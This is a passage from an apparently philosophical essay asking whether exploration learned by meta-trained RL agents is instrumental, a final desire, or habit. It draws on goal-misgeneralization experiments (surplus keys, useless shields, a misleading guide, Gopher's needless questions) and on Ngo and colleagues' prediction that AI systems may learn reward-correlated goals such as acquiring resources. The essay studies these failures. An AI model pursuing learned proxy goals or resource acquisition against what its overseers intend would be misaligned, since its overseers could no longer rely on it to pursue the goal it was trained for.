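Mikulik and colleagues also compared what happened inside the agents. In a bandit whose arms pay either 1 or 0, an optimal agent needs to remember only how often each arm has paid and how often it has failed. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the trained agent's memory states into those of the optimal agent, and found that the optimal agent, starting from the translated state, behaved much like the trained one. Translation in the other direction was less reliable. The researchers suspect that the trained networks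 keep track of details that don't matter. For example, a network might treat heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different, even when only the number of heads is relevant.

In the bandit tasks, the translator often worked about as well on the memory states of untrained networks as on those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large random network tends to give every history its own distinct state, from which the translator can recover the necessary counts. A match between memory states is therefore weak evidence that training has given the network anything like beliefs about the arms. A match in what the agents do with those states is better evidence, and the researchers looked for both kinds of match together.

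These results support the first half of the instrumental argument for small tasks, because the trained agents earned about as much reward from exploring as possible without any bonus. Mikulik and colleagues say that the result requires a network that can represent an optimal strategy and training that reaches it, and that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

### Optimal behavior without means and ends

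An agent has an instrumental desire for information only if it seeks the information because it expects this to lead to reward. Exploration that increases reward is not enough, since it could do so even if the agent did not represent anything as a means to anything else.

The optimal agent in the bandit experiment, for example, relies on Gittins indices, which the researchers calculated in advance. Each arm's index is a single number based on its record, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm with few pulls gets a higher index than its average payout alone would justify, because another pull might show that it is better than it seems. But the index doesn't separate the expected payout from the benefit of finding out more. The agent only has to keep its counts and look up the index, because the reasoning about what the information is for took place when the indices were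 calculated.

A trained network could work in much the same way. Over many thousands of tasks, the outer loop can adjust the weights so that the network explores after the histories that make exploring worthwhile. The network would then do so without expecting anything from exploring, so its optimal behavior also fits the claim that learned exploration is a habit.

The comparison can't rule out a final desire either. Mikulik and colleagues compared bandit agents by their rewards, so a difference in behavior counted only if it changed the reward. An agent that liked information for its own sake, but only enough to choose the more informative of two equally profitable arms, would match the optimal agent perfectly. A stronger liking would lower its reward in training, and the outer loop would tend to reduce it, at least in situations that came up often. The argument from optimality therefore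 limits how strong a final desire for information could be in those situations, but it doesn't show what the agent would do in situations that training never included.

Supporters of the instrumental claim could reply that this requirement is too strict. We often explain animals' behavior by what they want without knowing whether they reason from means to ends, and "it explores to get reward" predicts the trained agent's behavior across many bandits. That is a good reason to use the explanation as a summary. But in these experiments, an explanation in terms of stored rules makes the same predictions, so we can't infer from the summary's success which mechanism the agent has.

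### When training teaches agents not to explore

The argument also assumes that training on total reward produces agents that explore when exploring increases total reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found simple tasks in which it does not. One is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls, in which the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine arms vary between bandits and are centered on 0, but the best of the nine typically averages about 1.5. An agent that wants reward should use some early pulls to look for that arm.

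Norman and Clune trained agents on this bandit with RL², the standard method described earlier. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the first arm and collected exactly 50 points. The five runs averaged 56.1, while Thompson sampling, which doesn't have to learn how to explore, averaged 123.3. When the researchers lowered the first arm's payout to 0, the average for RL² rose to 117.9, even though less reward was available.

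This happens because an agent has to learn to use what it finds before exploring can raise its reward. At the start of training, it can't reliably return to a good arm after finding one. By exploring, it gives up the certain 0.5 for little in return, so the outer loop makes exploring less likely. Once the agent stops exploring, it no longer finds good arms and so can't learn to return to them. Each step raises the agent's reward at that point in training, but the agent ends up far below the best possible score.

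In another task, the agent moves around a grid of 81 squares and can see only its own coordinates. The grid holds eight objects with values between −4 and 2. The agent loses 1 point on average the first time it finds an object. Only a third of the objects have positive values, and these are worth 1 point on average. To gain overall from finding an object, the agent therefore needs more than three later attempts in which it returns to the object if it was good and avoids it if it was bad. With ten attempts in all, exploring raises its total score only if it uses its discoveries correctly more than a third of the time.

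The hint in Wang and colleagues' bandit is much easier to benefit from. Pulling the informative arm instead of an ordinary one earns the agent 0.85 fewer points on average. On each of its four remaining pulls, the agent gains 4 points by choosing the target instead of another ordinary arm. The hint makes up for the initial loss if it raises the chance of hitting the target on each of those pulls by only about 5 percentage points over choosing ordinary arms at random. An agent that is still bad at using information can do that, which may be why training succeeded there.

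Norman and Clune also tested two more elaborate methods. VariBAD trains the agent to estimate which task it is in, and HyperX adds a bonus for novel states that shrinks to zero during training. The table shows average total rewards, including those for First-Explore, the researchers' own method.

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, exploring costs reward | 127.7 | 56.1 | — | — |
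| Bandit, exploring costs nothing | 128.4 | 117.9 | — | — |
| Grid, exploring costs reward | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grid, exploring brings reward | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze, exploring costs reward | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

On the costly grid, agents trained with RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. HyperX agents moved more while the bonus lasted, but mostly to squares they had already visited, and they too learned to stay still as the bonus disappeared. Training HyperX for ten times as long did not change this.

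In the maze, each of three goals gives +1 with a probability of 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent gets four attempts. It can collect from only one goal per attempt. Trying an unknown goal costs 0.4 points on average and has a 0.3 chance of revealing a goal worth 1 point on every later attempt. The expected gain from trying one is therefore

−0.4 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on the first attempt
−0.4 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.2 on the second
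−0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = −0.1 on the third

An agent that explored purely for reward would try one goal, try another if the first was bad, and, if that was bad too, give up without trying the last. It would earn at most 0.64 points on average. Agents trained with RL² and VariBAD spun in place and earned zero in every run.

### A failure of training

These results don't show that any agent explores for its own sake. The agents that failed hardly explored, so they had no learned exploration that could be instrumental, final or habitual. Supporters of the instrumental claim can say that training got stuck before it produced an agent that pursued total reward well. Their claim is about agents that did learn to explore, so the failures Norman and Clune report are compatible with it.

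The reply is correct, but it gives up part of the original argument, which was that the agent will explore when doing so increases total reward because the outer loop rewards this. After these experiments, we can't infer this without checking how the agent behaves. Norman and Clune suggest that DeepMind's AdA may also struggle to give up reward in order to explore, since it seemed to maximize the reward of its current attempt, but they did not test this. The "hypothesis-driven exploration" described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* may therefore depend on tasks in which exploring means giving up little reward.

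The easier grid makes it even harder to identify the agent's reasons. Every object in it has a value between 0 and 2, so going to an unvisited square brings immediate reward on average. An agent that cared only about its next few rewards would go there even if it had no memory. Agents trained with each of the methods learned to move around this grid, but we can't infer from their movement that they were seeking information for any purpose. Exploration is much better evidence of an interest in information when the agent must first give up reward to explore, but standard training is most likely to fail on tasks that require this.

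First-Explore succeeds by training one policy to explore and another to collect reward. The reward-collecting policy learns to get as much reward as possible in a single attempt, using what earlier attempts have revealed. Training reinforces an exploratory attempt when the reward-collecting policy then does better than it had before. The exploring policy gets no credit for reward it collects itself. After training, the designers try different numbers of exploratory attempts and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

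The system as a whole explores for the sake of reward, but it's hard to find an instrumental desire in any part of it. The exploring policy doesn't take the downsides of exploring into account. Norman and Clune warn that a robot cook trained this way might try dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen, because penalties would have little effect on its exploration. The system also switches to exploiting after a fixed number of attempts, whether or not it has found the information it needs. The designers run a search to decide how much information is worth gathering, and the agent doesn't revise that decision in a new task.

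### Bonuses that cancel out

A programmed bonus can also be subordinate to the task. Lidayan and colleagues show how to construct one that encourages exploration during learning without changing which learning strategy is best. The designers first choose a function φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every history. It might be the number of rooms the agent has visited. The bonus at each step is then

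γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

Over three steps, with later bonuses discounted as usual, the total is

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) = γ³φ₃ − φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel over any number of steps, leaving only a starting term and a final term. The starting potential φ₀ is the same whatever the agent does. In an endless task, the final term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded, and in a task with a fixed end, the designers can set the final potential to zero. Every strategy's total then changes by the same amount, so the strategy that was best for the task reward remains best.

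Suppose γ is 1 and the potential counts the new rooms an agent has entered. An agent that enters 12 rooms receives 12 points along the way and loses all 12 at the end, whereas with an ordinary novelty bonus it would keep them. An agent that takes the final loss into account gains nothing from entering a room unless the room helps with the task.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a similar result in 1999 for potentials that depend only on the physical state. Lidayan and colleagues extend it to potentials that depend on everything the agent has learned. They also prove a converse, that any bonus without this form makes a worse learning strategy look best in some tasks.

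The researchers tested the idea by meta-training agents on a two-armed bandit with ten pulls. One arm gave 1 point with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1. Without a bonus, the agents at first switched between arms too much and gradually learned to stop. The researchers then set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm gave a point first. With this bonus, the agents learned good strategies sooner and still reached the optimal one. When the researchers used the number of pulls directly as the bonus, the agents never reached the optimal strategy, because if the poor arm gave a point first, they could earn the most by continuing to pull it, whatever it gave afterward.

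This bonus encouraged agents to exploit, not to explore, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't test a subordinate reward for novelty. Another of their experiments comes closer, although it used ordinary reinforcement learning instead of meta-RL. The agent had 100 levers, only one of which ever gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With this bonus, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and it still learned to pull only the rewarding lever. An agent whose bonus for varied behavior lacked the canceling form kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

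These bonuses complicate the claim that a novelty bonus gives an agent a basic appetite. With a canceling bonus, the value of each history falls by exactly its potential, from V to V − φ. Once the agent's estimates reflect this, its learning signal is

r + [γφ(h′) − φ(h)] + γ[V(h′) − φ(h′)] − [V(h) − φ(h)] = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

where h and h′ are the histories before and after the step and r is the task reward. The potentials disappear, and what remains is the signal that the agent would have had without a bonus. An unexpected new room now produces a positive signal only if it brings task reward or improves the prospect of it. Early in training, before the estimates have adjusted, a new room produces a positive signal simply because it is new. On the reward-based theory, the agent would arguably begin with a basic appetite for novelty and lose it as its estimates improved, even though the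 formula for its bonus stayed the same throughout.

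## The case that learned exploration has become a final desire

People sometimes keep wanting something they first wanted only as a means, even after it stops being useful. Learned exploration might change in the same way, so that an agent that began exploring to get task reward ends up wanting information even when it can bring no more reward.

### From means to end

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill had to explain how people can want virtue for its own sake if, as he held, happiness is the only thing anyone ultimately wants. He compared virtue to money, which people often want to have more than they want to spend. He thought people associate money with the many pleasures it accompanies, until having it becomes pleasant too and is part of what they count as happiness instead of a means to it. He thought virtue could become part of happiness in the same way.

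The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that an adult's motives can become independent of the ones they grew from. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. The need to earn a living explains how the longing began but no longer sustains it, because sailing has become a motive in its own right. Allport gave more evidence that this happens than explanation of how, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. For example, rats whose ears an experimenter had irritated kept scratching after their ears had healed, but they may simply have formed a habit. Mill had already observed that a settled purpose can outlast the desire behind it through habit.

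The philosopher David Schmidtz argues in *Choosing Ends* (1994) that people can also adopt final ends for instrumental reasons. Someone who wants something to live for can get it only by coming to care about something else, such as practicing medicine, for its own sake. Medicine would not give her a purpose if she cared about it only as a way of having one. Schmidtz calls her original aim a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by bringing another end into being. She adopts the new end for an instrumental reason but then pursues it as a final end.

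Mill's mechanism is the closest to reward learning, and it resembles Schroeder's proposal about the infant who comes to want its mother's presence. Schmidtz's mechanism requires someone who can consider which desires to have, and an agent in a maze presumably can't. But the outer loop could have a similar effect without reflection. Working out what each piece of information is worth can take a lot of computation. If an agent that simply liked information did nearly as well with less computation, training could produce the liking because it is useful, as caring about medicine is useful to Schmidtz's doctor.

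### What the training record leaves open

If gathering information increases reward in nearly every training task, the reward record fits a final desire for information just as well as an instrumental one, as in the maze example at the beginning. Which desire the agent develops then depends on other factors, such as the network's design and random initial weights.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a more general prediction in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. All else equal, they expect future AI systems to be more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Their example is acquiring resources, which helps with so many tasks that training might reinforce it as a goal. Information is at least as widely useful. They offer the prediction as a heuristic rather than a measured result, and they don't specify how strong the correlation has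 to be.

Ngo and colleagues describe a system as having an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored outcome. They add in a note that, on a strict reading of "consistently", the system would have to pursue the outcome even when it is not useful for anything else, so only final goals would qualify. They also point out that whatever helped with many training tasks will probably be useful after training, for much the same reasons. A final desire for information would therefore be hard to notice in ordinary use, because the information would usually be useful for something else.

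*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests two further reasons why an agent may learn to pursue a proxy instead of the rewarded goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or it may be available more often. Information is available more often in a maze, since an agent can discover something in almost every room but reaches the exit only once. It is less clear that information depends on simpler features, because the agent has to remember the other rooms to recognize one as new, while an exit may look the same in every maze.

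Standard meta-RL counts against this argument, because the agent often already knows the solution on later attempts at a task. In the two-attempt maze of Duan and colleagues, an agent that has found the target on its first attempt only loses points if it looks into unseen corridors on its second. Many of the training tasks therefore include a period when exploring no longer helps the agent earn reward, and the outer loop penalizes an agent that keeps exploring for its own sake.

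This pressure is weaker where exploring takes little time, and it disappears where the agent has no better use for its time. Training might also leave the desire in place and add an exception. Ngo and colleagues note that a system could learn a goal that is imperfectly correlated with reward, with narrow exceptions where the correlation fails. For example, an agent might want information except when it has already found the target in a maze like those it trained on. It would perform well in training, but the exception might not apply in an unfamiliar environment.

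### Keys without chests

The best-known experiment in which an agent kept pursuing a learned means after it stopped being useful involved collecting keys, not exploration. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a game called Keys and Chests, in which an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests, using up one key per chest. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, not for picking up keys.

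The researchers trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with four keys and eight chests, for example, every key can open a chest. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, the agent has no use for more than four keys.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, while chests remained unopened, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers conclude that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They classify this as a case of an agent learning an instrumental goal as its objective.

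They support the conclusion with a description of the agent's behavior and a graph of its average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. They do not report the number of surplus keys, so the strength of the preference is unknown. Delay also had little effect on the agent's return, because with a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps before the last chest would reduce that chest's value by only about 5%.

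The agent's interest in surplus keys could still be instrumental. In training there was always another chest to open, so the agent never had a chance to learn that a key can be useless, and it may still have expected each key to open a chest. Its desire for each key would be final only if it wanted the key without expecting to open a chest with it, and the experiment doesn't show what it expected.

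The agent's pursuit of the keys on display is hard to explain whether it wanted keys for their own sake or for opening chests, because it already had those keys. It may have mistaken the display for part of the maze, or training may have given it a tendency to move toward anything that looks like a key. The network had no memory and responded only to the current image, so this tendency would have been enough to earn reward in training.

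An agent's value estimates may show what it expects. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward to come. The researchers compared the two in another game, CoinRun, where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The critic had also learned the wrong thing, since its estimates over 950 images were much higher near the end of the level and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

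But the actor and the critic had gone wrong in different ways. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's reward estimate was highest just before the wall. If the agent had acted on those estimates, it would have stopped or turned back. A critic that predicted reward from surplus keys would therefore be poor evidence that the agent collected them because of that prediction. The result is also a problem for Pober's version of the reward-based theory, which identifies desire with the states that represent expected reward, because here the agent did not pursue what those states represented as most rewarding.

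### Shields without monsters

A similar experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* has a better comparison group. The agent moves around a grid that initially contains five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Picking up a shield earns nothing, and shields are useless without monsters.

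The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and others in episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They then tested all the agents for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed every monster early on, after which they should have gone only for apples. The agents trained in longer episodes did, picking up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The agents trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples.

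These agents could see the whole grid, including the absence of monsters, so they differ from the commuter who hasn't heard the news. But they may not have learned what the absence meant. They also collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have. That would fit a mixed desire, like the father's desire for his child to do well. However, the result is an average over eight trained networks, and some may have cared about shields much more than others.

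The comparison is more informative about exploration than the keys are. Agents that had experienced monster-free periods in training treated shields as a means and stopped collecting them when they were useless. Agents trained over several attempts at each task have comparable experience with information, because they also practice acting when they already know the solution. By analogy, their exploration is more likely to have remained instrumental than the shield collecting of the agents trained on short episodes, at least in situations like those in training.

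None of these experiments was meant to settle whether an agent has desires. *Goal Misgeneralization* states that its definition of goal misgeneralization does not require an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets a somewhat higher standard. It compares how probable the agent's path would be for something pursuing a goal and for a "device", a fixed rule that responds to what is in front of it.

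The researchers calculated these probabilities for scripted paths on a grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-pursuer was 0.9999 when it led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it came across a memorized route. The calculation can distinguish competent pursuit from some kinds of rule-following. But the only goals it included were squares to reach, so it can't show whether an agent wants a square for its own sake or for what it might find there.

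### Trusting the wrong guide

In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from task to task. It gains points for the correct next sphere, loses points for a wrong one, and receives its past rewards as an input, so it could find the order by trial and error. But in training, a second player often accompanied it and visited the spheres correctly, so the agent learned to follow that player and remember the order.

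The researchers then replaced the second player with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway, lost points again and again, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It had the rewards it needed to discover the mistake, but didn't use them to change its behavior. (During training it had also practiced predicting the other player's position, which may have encouraged it to pay attention to that player, though it received no reward for following.)

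Following the other player had been a means of getting information, and the agent kept doing it when the information was harmful. But it neglected the much better information in its own rewards, which would be strange if it wanted information for its own sake. If it had acquired a final desire, that desire was more likely for following the other player than for learning about the world. In other agents too, what researchers call "exploration" may be a tendency toward a particular activity that was informative in training, such as entering side passages or picking things up.

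### A question with no unknowns

The case closest to exploration comes from a language model that had no reinforcement learning for the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a test of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on simple arithmetic expressions containing letters. The prompt described a computer that asks for the values of any unknown variables and then evaluates the expression. It also included ten example conversations, each with exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked two questions before answering.

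The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 different prompts for each number of unknowns. With one unknown it generally asked one question, and with three it asked three. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. The researchers describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

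Asking a question gathers information, but it also delays the answer and takes up the user's time. Asking was necessary in all ten examples, but the model also asked in the new case, where it didn't need to. This is much closer to needless exploration than collecting spare keys is, because keys are not information.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model was continuing a pattern. It was trained to predict text, and in every example a question followed the first request, so it could produce another question there without wanting anything. It did adjust the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but those cases also began with a question, so they fit this explanation too. The instruction to answer when all values are known should have prevented the error, but the examples apparently had more influence.

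The case also doesn't show a final desire for information. Asking what 6 is can't satisfy a desire to know things for their own sake, because the answer is already in the question. Asking questions usually produces information, but the model kept doing it when there was none to gain, so at most it would have a final desire to ask questions. A clearer case would be if the model asked about something it didn't know and had no use for, such as why the user wanted the sum.

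### How many training levels it takes

If pursuing the means fails to achieve the end in some training tasks, the outer loop has an error to correct. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such tasks have to be for this correction to happen in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could do as well as possible on the proxy goal but badly on the true goal.

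They first prove that ordinary training can fail when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy might get the best possible score on the other 99% and zero on the distinguishing levels. Its average score would be at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could stop at this agent. The proof does not show that this outcome is likely.

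They then trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from none to all. In the first kind, the goal was cheese, which was in the top left corner in most levels. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels.

With ordinary training, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing before the agents reliably pursued the true goal in Keys and Chests and in the maze with cheese in the corner. In the maze with the dish, 1% was enough. The CoinRun researchers had found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. The threshold evidently varies, and it would be unwise to apply any of these figures to exploration. But they show that a means can still look like an end after training has included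 some cases where it is useless.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Training favors levels with high regret instead of drawing all levels evenly. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret on levels where this wastes time, so it practices those levels more. The researchers prove that, if the levels are selected perfectly, an agent trained to minimize its worst regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

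Real selectors have to estimate regret. In Keys and Chests, one selector used the agent's highest score so far on a level as its estimate of the best possible return. When there are few chests, an agent rarely opens them all by chance, so this estimate was too low and the levels seemed to have little regret. Agents trained using this estimate and the more flexible of the two selection methods did worse than agents trained the ordinary way. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, the same method kept agents on the true goal at every nonzero share they tested.

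This suggests that two features of the automatic curriculum for DeepMind's AdA worked against a final desire for information, though this is an inference from the two designs that neither study tested. First, the curriculum favored tasks where AdA's value estimates were wrong, which is a rough substitute for regret. If AdA had begun to explore for its own sake, it would have wasted time on tasks where it already knew enough, and a curriculum that tracked regret would have given it more of those tasks. Second, the curriculum used only the last attempt at each task, when exploring could no longer help a later attempt.

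But errors in value estimates can miss tasks where AdA explores needlessly. Suppose AdA could earn 10 points on its last attempt but always wanders about and earns 6. Its regret is 4. Once it has learned to expect 6, the error in its estimate is close to zero, so a curriculum based on that error would not prioritize the task. The inference therefore only weakly supports the view that AdA's exploration stayed instrumental. The support would be stronger if the pool contained many tasks where exploring meant giving up a lot of reward, but exploring in XLand probably required AdA to give up little.

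### A reward inside the network

Another argument for a final desire starts from the inner loop. According to Wang and colleagues, the inner loop can be a complete reinforcement learning procedure that differs greatly from the one that trained the weights, including in how it explores. It might also differ in what it treats as a reward.

Suppose the learned procedure has its own learning signal, which rises when the agent finds something out, whether or not the discovery brings points. The agent would then become more inclined, within the task, to do whatever led to the discovery. On the reward-based theory, the agent would therefore want information for its own sake. This desire could also last from one task to the next. The agent's memory is empty at the start of each task, but its weights are arranged so that the signal will appear again, much as Schroeder's theory requires.

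There is some reason to think that training could produce such a signal. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, an outer loop that optimized only task reward produced a separate reward network that rewarded agents for visiting new places. Lidayan and colleagues argue that a bonus helps learners that can't take their own future learning into account. If the procedure inside a network has the same weakness, an internal bonus could help it too. A network that has reached the optimal strategy would gain nothing from a bonus, so the argument applies best to agents that explore well but imperfectly.

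Researchers would need to know what the learning signal responds to, because a purely instrumental learner also reacts to information. In the bandit with the informative arm, knowing the target's location was worth 4.45 points to an agent with four pulls left. Telling the agent the location should therefore make its learning signal jump by 4.45, even if it cares only about points and has received no reward. If such an agent is told after its last pull, the signal should stay at zero. A positive signal then would be evidence that the information itself served as a reward.

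Existing research makes it plausible that networks can contain learning procedures, but it provides less evidence on this further point. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the brain works in a similar way. On their account, learning driven by dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex until its activity carries out a second, more efficient learning procedure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) describes structured representations that emerge in the activity of meta-trained networks during training. It also presents reward-prediction errors from an artificial agent. But the algorithm that trains the weights can produce such errors even if the network has not learned to compute an error signal itself.

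*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes an intervention on this kind of model. The researchers modified the network to imitate other researchers' experiments, which had blocked or boosted dopamine's error signals in rats choosing between two options. Interventions like this can show how a reward error influences later choices, but they don't show that information with no bearing on reward produces such an error.

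The most direct evidence of an error signal inside a network comes from a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks, which it could solve from the contents of its prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found features that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Interventions on these features indicated that the model used them to calculate the errors and the values of actions. Nobody had built this signal into Llama, which was trained only to predict the next piece of text.

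This supports one premise of the inner-loop argument, because it shows that a network can compute a reward error without changing its weights. But the errors that Demircan and colleagues identified concern reward in the task, and a model that cared only about points would need them too. Llama also didn't acquire them through meta-RL. Its training text presumably included many descriptions of people and animals learning from reward, and a model might compute how surprised such a learner would be in order to predict what the learner will do next. The signal would then be part of Llama's representation of a learner, and even a feature that responded to useless information might show only that Llama predicts learners will be curious.

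## The case that learned exploration is a habit

An agent can explore well without a desire driving it. Wang and colleagues trained agents on a task in which two unfamiliar pictures appear side by side, up to ten times. One picture, chosen arbitrarily, always earns 1 point and the other always loses 1, and they change sides at random. The first choice is a guess, but from the second trial on, a successfully trained agent always chose the rewarded picture, even when it had never seen either picture in training. A short rule produces the same choices: pick either picture, then stay with it if it earned a point and switch if it lost one. An agent that follows this rule gathers information and uses it perfectly, but doesn't have to want the information or expect anything from it. The choices alone therefore don't show that the agent tries a picture in order to find out which one is rewarded.

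According to the habit claim, all learned exploration is habit. A trained policy maps each history of observations, actions and rewards to an action, and some of those actions happen to be informative. The outer loop produced this policy because information was useful in training, but it doesn't follow that the agent explores now because information is useful. DeepMind's AdA stopped trying out objects once a demonstration had shown it a simple rule, but a supporter of the habit claim can reply that the demonstration was part of the history AdA responded to.

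### Dretske on learning and reasons

Fred Dretske separates the same two questions in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A triggering cause sets off behavior, and a structuring cause is the reason the system is arranged so that this trigger has this effect. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In a maze, the sight of an unvisited passage triggers the agent's turn into it, and training is the structuring cause.

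Dretske looks for an agent's reasons mainly in its training rather than among the causes that trigger its behavior. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his view with a rat that learns to press a lever when a light is on. From the start, a state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but it has no effect on the rat's paws. Pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on, so this state gradually comes to cause pressing because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske holds that the state thereby comes to represent the light and becomes a simple belief, which helps to explain why the rat presses. So the rat's own reasons can explain behavior that was shaped by its results.

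Dretske holds that thought governs a system's behavior only if the system learned to respond to its internal states as it does. A thermostat contains something that indicates the temperature and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that connection for the engineer's own purposes. A connection produced by evolution isn't enough either. Butlin reports Dretske's example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that varies with the season, but it didn't learn to respond to that state, so thought doesn't govern what it does.

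By this standard, the trained explorer seems to belong with the rat. Some state of its network indicates unvisited passages and came to cause turns into them because of what it indicates. Dretske might have disagreed. According to Butlin, he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. Dretske's claim is hard to apply to a network whose designers specify how it learns but not what it learns.

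Even if the explorer belongs with the rat, it may still explore out of habit. Haas describes two systems that animals use to choose learned actions. The habit-based system relies on how well an action has turned out before in similar situations. The goal-directed system uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. A rat that presses the lever out of habit and one that presses it to get food may have had the same training, and both could meet Dretske's conditions for acting on a belief that the light is on. Those conditions concern how the belief came to influence the rat's movements, not whether the rat expects food. Lockery and Stich also doubt that Dretske's account is a good model of human thought, though they consider it useful in animal psychology.

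Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because under them AlexNet, a program that labels images, would count as an agent. AlexNet learned to respond to internal states that indicate, say, pandas, but its labels don't affect which images it receives next. Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning process must be sensitive to how an action helps to bring about later reward. A network trained to imitate an optimal explorer would fail this condition no matter how well it explored.

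This condition also concerns the agent's past. Butlin considers defining action by the reasoning an agent does when it acts, but objects that some reinforcement learning agents reason hardly more than AlexNet does. An agent could therefore have goals in Butlin's sense without expecting anything from exploring. But if later reward played no part in its training, it would fail Butlin's condition too.

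### Training without credit for later attempts

Rentschler and Roberts removed later reward from training in this way. Their method has one discount factor for the steps within an attempt and another, here called γₐ, for the passage from one attempt to the next. In their bandit, training moves the estimated value of a pull toward

payout + γₐ × (the estimated value of the best next pull)

With γₐ at 0.9, a pull that reveals a good arm can get credit for the better pulls that follow, whereas with γₐ at 0 only the immediate payout counts. Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to depend on credit for later attempts, but in the bandit, agents trained with γₐ at 0 still varied their choices at first and became more consistent later. Their performance was not appreciably worse.

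In Frozen Lake, removing this credit lowered the score from 0.670 ± 0.074 to 0.408 ± 0.089, where 0 is the score for random behavior. The agents still received credit for later steps within the same attempt, so they could learn to search for a goal they might reach before the attempt ended. Much of the 0.408 may therefore come from searching that led to reward within the same attempt.

The bandit result challenges the instrumental claim, or at least the usual account of how an instrumental desire would arise. On that account, training reinforces a search for information because reward follows later. In the bandit experiment, no later reward could reinforce the search, yet the agents seemed to explore. Whatever caused this behavior might also cause some of the exploration in agents that do get credit for later reward.

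Rentschler and Roberts attribute the result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and then updates its estimates. Suppose that every payout probability was equally likely at the start, and that one arm has paid on two of three pulls while a second has failed on its only pull. Their expected payouts are 0.6 and 0.33. A greedy agent would always pull the first arm, but Thompson sampling would pull the second 20% of the time, because both payout probabilities are still uncertain enough that the second arm's draw is sometimes higher. If the first arm had paid on 20 of 30 pulls and the second on 0 of 10, it would pull the second less than once in 10,000 times. Exploration fades as evidence accumulates, even though the method never calculates the value of information.

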